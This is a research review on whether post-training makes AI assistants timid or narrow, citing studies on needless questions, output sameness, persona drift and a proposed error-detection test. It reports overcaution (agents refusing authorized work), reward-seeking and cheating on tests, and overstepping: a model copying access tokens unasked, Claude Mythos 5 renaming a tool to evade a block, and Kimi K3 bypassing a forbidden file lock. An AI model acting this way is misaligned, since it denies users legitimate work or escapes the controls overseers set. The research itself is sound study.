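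When agents do ask questions, many are unnecessary. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about requirements the user had already stated, and only 24% were about something the user had left out. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a similar test on mobile phones, even the best agent asked for just 44% of the information it could get only by asking, and 23% to 40% of agents' questions were unnecessary.

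Asking a question the user has just answered is weak evidence of dependence, because it looks more like careless reading. We would expect a dependent assistant to ask the user to settle small matters it could settle itself, such as which of two equally good file names to use.

There is better evidence for needless refusal. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested models as their providers ship them, in situations where the available evidence had already settled whether an action was safe. According to Pochampally's summary, the models wrongly held up authorized work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work. *AgentBoundary* (2026) compares tasks that have the same tools and steps and differ only in the facts that make an action authorized or forbidden, which helps separate refusal from incompetence. Pochampally reports that agents in that test blocked forbidden actions well but often refused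 authorized ones that looked risky.

A simpler explanation for these refusals than a narrow role is that training taught the models to react to alarming words. A model that refuses to delete a test database because "delete" sounds dangerous might still readily reorganize the whole project.

An agent that asks for permission too often can make people less careful. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. An agent that asks about everything can therefore get less supervision on the requests that matter.

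### Sameness and stock replies

Language models tend to repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They measured similarity by converting each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies exceeded 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired replies. Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

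The comparison with random pairs exaggerates the effect. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that two answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to two different questions. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But the models' most common metaphor, time as a river, is also among the oldest human ones, and nobody has measured how varied people's answers to these requests would be.

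Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) investigated the source of this sameness in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They compared 13 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Olmo 3, an openly published model, measuring how much 16 answers to each prompt differed in meaning. After full post-training, two versions kept 38% and 34% of the original model's variety. Versions trained only with rewards, without example answers, kept 93% on average.

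Most of the first version's loss of variety came when it learned from example answers written by two other models. Its developers then built the second version from that narrowed checkpoint, training it on examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. This is what one would expect if narrow examples cause sameness, and it suggests that some of the effect is reversible.

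Less variety can also mean fewer mistakes. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model and the post-trained versions could all solve 94% to 97% of the problems when given 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the original model was right 56% of the time and the first post-trained version 93%, so post-training had made an existing ability reliable. The trade-off was starker in fiction. The post-trained models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the original model's, but a set of 16 contained the equivalent of fewer than three distinct stories, down from about seven.

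Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot solve the problem alone, but the change they tested was to stop the model from reasoning in writing before it answered. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the requests, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea then made up about 35% of the replies they could classify, down from 48%, although the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. So a model has some alternatives it seldom uses by default, roughly as the hypothesis predicts.

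Sameness in metaphors is still a poor measure of judgment. A doctor can use good judgment and give every patient with a sprained ankle the same advice. A better test is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the answer changes. Pochampally's paired scenarios do this, and the models' choices moved in the expected direction in only 46% to 71% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, yet its rate of acting did not change in any of the 12 pairs meant to make a mistake more serious. Some of those pairs also changed other things, but a model that acts just as readily whatever the stakes is much closer to giving stock replies than one that favors river metaphors.

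### How a narrow rule might spread

Askell and colleagues suggest how training could narrow a model's identity. They write that training Claude even in quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on its "understanding of who Claude is". Their example is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. The model might learn only the rule, or it might generalize that it is "the kind of entity that cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs, and then become defensive about medicine, law and anything else that could go wrong.

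This is one reason Anthropic generally prefers to explain its aims and cultivate judgment rather than impose strict rules. Anthropic presents the mechanism as its current understanding and illustrates it with a hypothetical case, not an experiment. This account deserves some weight because Anthropic trains these models and can see effects that outsiders can't, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism works as described.

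There is even less evidence that models prefer a familiar role when someone offers them a wider one. Lu and colleagues found that models told to act as a lawyer, an economist or a debugger usually took on the work but still identified themselves as AI systems. Since they did the work and the description was true, this doesn't show that they were clinging to an old role. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models' internal states away from the assistant persona, some of them described themselves less accurately, inventing human names and birthplaces.

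Refusals can also be misleading evidence of an over-narrowed identity. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every call in one set of choices about itself, even though nothing outside the test depended on them. The refusals came with a code from a safety filter that gave no reason, so the filter may have blocked the questions before the assistant persona had any bearing on them. If so, they don't show that the model's role leaves no place for choices of its own. On one task, about autonomy, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain option came first. A settled identity should not depend on the order of two options. Two other recent Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, refused nothing.

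### Learning what graders reward

Prisonization has a counterpart in *reward-seeking*, in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even when its developers or users want something else. Models learn this behavior during training, so like prisonization it is something acquired rather than lost. The parallel is imperfect because Clemmer's prisoners learned mainly from one another and often sided against the staff. A reward-seeking model is more like Gruenberg's "good patient".

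Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

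| Checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader supposedly wanted. This is stronger evidence of change than most prison surveys could offer, because both checkpoints come from a single training run and the researchers controlled what each one learned about the grader. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied. The run trained capabilities without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

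Højmark and colleagues also examined a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had already been trained to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This is some experimental evidence that the effects of training a narrow habit can spread, although here the training increased attention to the grader and did not produce a timid self-image.

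A reward-seeking model need not be passive. The later checkpoint broke its promise in order to get the job done. But if graders reward caution, reward-seeking could lead a model to ask needless questions and give stock replies. Someone who saw only that behavior could not tell whether the model had a narrow identity or had simply learned what scores well.

### The case for a firm role

A wider role also has dangers. Lu and colleagues asked three models to act as 275 different characters and recorded their *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They used the average difference between the default assistant and all the other characters as a scale, the Assistant Axis, to track a model during a conversation. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant persona, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the model's own nature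 moved them away from it.

This drift can lead to harmful responses. Lu and colleagues had the models play a character for one turn, then asked them a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further a model moved from the assistant persona, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Models that stayed close to that persona very rarely gave one. In one long conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a simulated user who was talking about leaving the world behind.

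Lu and colleagues then kept the activations of two models from falling below a typical assistant level. This cut harmful replies to prompts that used a character to get around the models' limits by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. That is a strong argument for a stable role. But none of those tests measures whether a model raises a problem unasked, so the method could have made the models narrower without anyone noticing. The three models studied were also fairly small by current standards, and other AI models played the users in most of the conversations.

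The results also count somewhat against the hypothesis. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. A role that one tearful conversation can dislodge does not confine a model much, though it might still be narrow while the model stays in it.

Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, and they favor such rules where mistakes would be very serious. Models can follow clear rules well. When Pochampally wrote the policy out in full, the three models tested decided correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. But Askell and colleagues also insist that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", because people also lose something when a model doesn't help.

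Agents that do too much provide the most direct evidence against the hypothesis. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects several cases that developers have reported themselves. An OpenAI model copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a programming tool by giving the tool another name.

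Lim and Neo also ran 900 tests on three models. They cut real coding sessions short and had another AI model continue them as the user, steering toward situations that might tempt an agent to overstep. On a scale from 1 to 10, average overreach was 1.4 to 1.5, and about seven in ten sessions got the lowest score. But when the user only asked a question, such as why some code was slow, Kimi K3 was about twice as likely as the next-highest model to treat it as an instruction to change something. It also kept bypassing a lock on files after a written rule had forbidden this, while the other two models stopped entirely.

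Some of this is compatible with a narrow identity, since an agent could go to absurd lengths to finish its assigned task and still say nothing about a problem outside it. But if timid and reckless agents both count as over-narrowed, no result could refute the hypothesis. To be testable, it has to predict low initiative outside the assigned task, and an agent that rewrites code when asked a simple question is a counterexample.

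### A test with an unmentioned error

Suppose a researcher prepares 100 tasks, each with an error the user doesn't mention. In one, the user asks the model to rewrite a report in a friendlier tone, and the report's budget table shows the wrong total. The model has no instruction to check the table, but nearly any user would want to know about the error.

The researcher gives the tasks to the default assistant, to the same assistant with a note that it may raise anything it thinks the user would want to know, and to an earlier checkpoint without the note. These invented numbers show how many of the 100 errors each one mentions:

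| Default assistant | Assistant told it may speak up | Earlier checkpoint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 75 | Later training suppressed the model's initiative |
| 20 | 22 | 75 | Later training damaged the ability to find errors |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | The model can find errors, but never mentioned them unprompted |
| 20 | 22 | 20 | The model was never good at finding errors |

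Only the first row supports the idea of an over-narrowed identity. The model can still find most of the errors, it used to mention them unprompted, and it starts again when given a sentence of permission. The assistant in the third row is just as quiet by default, but later training did not make it so, and in that respect it resembles a patient who was already withdrawn on the day of admission.

The second row needs one more check, because a model with a strong habit of silence might not mention errors even after a polite note. The researcher should ask directly whether the table adds up. If the model still finds only about 22 of the errors, it has lost the ability to find them. If it finds 80, it still has the ability and the note was too weak.

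Chance alone would not explain a rise from 20 to 80 in 100 tasks, but a model told to speak up may simply complain about everything. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, reports that wording that encouraged questions also produced many unnecessary ones, while more cautious wording led agents to guess silently when they should have asked. The researcher therefore also needs 100 matching tasks without errors, and should count a success only when the model names the actual mistake. If the assistant given permission to speak up raises 80 real errors but also invents problems in 70 clean reports, the note has mostly made it complain more, whether or not anything is wrong.

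Mentioning an error and correcting it should be scored separately, because an assistant that says a budget total looks wrong has shown initiative, but one that changes the budget without saying so has overstepped. The note giving permission could also hint that someone is scoring errors, and a reward-seeking model might respond to that hint rather than to the permission. Placing the note among ordinary instructions would make this less likely.

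The researcher should run all the conditions at the same time and repeat them. Yang and Wang found that Opus 5 rejected between 23 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. They could not tell whether the company had changed the model or its answers varied that much. Anyone who tested the default assistant one week and the permitted one the next could have mistaken such a difference for suppressed initiative.

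Developers can test an earlier checkpoint of a model, but researchers studying hospitals and prisons had no equivalent. Johnstone's team could not examine its patients as they had been before their first admission, and Banister's study lost many of the men who had been in prison longest. A saved checkpoint does not age, remains available for testing, and gains no practice from earlier tests. A developer could also make two copies of a checkpoint, train one in a narrow role and the other in a broader one, and then give both the same 100 tasks. Because the copies would be identical at the start, selection could not explain a difference between them.

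An earlier checkpoint is still an awkward comparison if it comes from before the model learned to follow instructions, because it might miss an error only because it went off topic. Allowing several attempts would help, since the original Olmo 3 solved far more of the school mathematics problems in 16 attempts than in one. A comparison across all of post-training also cannot show which stage made the model quieter. Karouzos and colleagues could compare the stages because Olmo 3's developers publish a checkpoint from each. Most commercial developers do not, so only they, or researchers they give access to, could run this test on the assistants that most people use.
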